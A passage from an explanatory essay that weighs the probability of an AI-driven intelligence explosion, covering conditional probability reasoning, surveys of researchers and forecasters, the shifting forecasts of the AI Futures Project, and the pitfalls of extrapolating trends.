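They discuss four sources of friction. Adding the requirement that AI can do the research gives five conditions:

1. AI can do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. The extra research effort outweighs diminishing returns.
3. Computing power and data do not run short.
4. The tasks that remain hard to automate do not hold everything back.
5. Slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, can be shortened or avoided.

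If the five conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or 33%. At 90% each it is 59%, and at 60% each it is 8%.

However, the conditions are not independent. AI that is good enough to do nearly all the research might also design cheaper experiments and take over the remaining tasks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research suits machines well, in which case each condition has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it suits them badly, in which case each has a 65% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to 44%. With perfect correlation, it would be 80%. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely, for example if rapid early automation uses up the easy improvements. In principle, if five conditions each have an 80% chance, the chance of all five can be anywhere from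 0 to 80%.

Counting other routes to an explosion raises the estimate. If software alone has a 33% chance of producing one, and better chips and growing revenue have a 20% chance of producing one if software fails, the total is 46%. But an explosion also requires that governments and companies don't stop it and that there is enough room for improvement, and an estimate that omits these conditions is too high. If each has an 80% chance of being met, the original 33% falls to 21%.

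Splitting the argument into many steps can bias the estimate. Someone who uses ten steps and cautiously gives each at most 90% can't get above 35% if they treat the steps as independent. It is safer to estimate each step's probability *given that the earlier ones have happened*, and to check the product against a direct estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues don't multiply probabilities for their conditions or give an overall probability in the main text. They conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion that is consistent with existing evidence. This establishes that an explosion is possible, but not how likely it is. On diminishing returns, they find that if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, assuming no other bottleneck appears. They call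 the evidence on computing power mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter.

### What have forecasters been asked?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about an intelligence explosion, and its *FAQ* lists four survey rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts gave each participant one of three related questions. One was how likely this argument was to be about right: if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A respondent could accept this conditional argument and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research. Thorstad, citing several surveys of AI researchers, says that a "nontrivial minority" endorse the singularity hypothesis.

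Other forecasts concern different events. METR (2025), with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a small pilot survey that included "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. The table also includes a survey from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

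| Source and date | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | Median 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | One person | AI can build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 | About 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Six authors | AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows it down | 35–65% |
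| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel and superforecasters | Year when AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) |

Only the first row is about acceleration. The others are about what AI will be able to do and when, and AI could reach any of these levels without progress speeding up much afterwards. To estimate the chance of an explosion from Clark's forecast, we also need the chance that progress would accelerate rapidly once AI can do the research. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of ten years in one at about 20%. Multiplying these by Clark's 60% gives 36% and 12%. Someone who gave automation by 2028 only a 10% chance would get 6% and 2%, but might still expect an explosion later.

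Wording also changes the answers. The 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. Forecasts that differ by almost 70 years on such similar questions can't be very precise.

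### Records and interests

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts often. Its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. By then, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

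In November, all the forecasters in the group came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

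Lifland and colleagues sensibly changed their forecast after a surprise, and publishing the old forecasts lets others check them. Their new estimate of February 2027 comes from keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3-fold, so some of the surprise may come from measurement error. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks they are moving in the right direction but gives such a researcher less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

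In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. This gap would not matter much by itself, because even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years if the length doubles every four months. Naam's more important claim is that task lengths are growing much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. His evidence covers only a few months at OpenAI, and the mix of tasks may have changed. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

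Forecasters on both sides have made mistakes. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). On any ordinary reading, he was wrong. Like Kurzweil's record, this is a reason to discount confident dates. But AI researchers as a group also had to revise their 50% date for automating all occupations, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

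Many of these people also have something to gain. Clark works for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zvi, *AI #195*), and investors pay more for a company they expect to transform the economy. Organisations that study the risks of AI attract more support when people take those risks seriously. A company that fears regulation has the opposite incentive, and critics who have publicly dismissed an explosion have reputations to protect. Chan and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting, outside audits and ways to limit the pace of automated research, which would be costly for the companies that employ some of them. This is some evidence that they are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Several of the authors also wrote the studies that the paper relies on, so its conclusion does not independently confirm their work.

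### Trends without causes

A common argument against an explosion is that every exponential levels off. This is true of physical processes, but the argument is useless without an estimate of where growth will level off. Someone who said in 1972 that the number of transistors on a chip couldn't keep doubling forever was right, but the doubling went on for decades. There may be no explosion if AI research levels off after a further tenfold improvement, but one could still happen if it levels off only after a billionfold improvement.

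The opposite mistake is to assume that a trend will continue because it has held so far. World population followed von Foerster's curve well until people began having fewer children as they grew richer. To extend a trend in AI, we need to know what has been driving it and whether that can continue. Growth in spending on chips could slow, for example, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI-generated data might make up the shortfall. Anyone who extends today's trend past 2028 is assuming that it will, or that progress will come to need less data.
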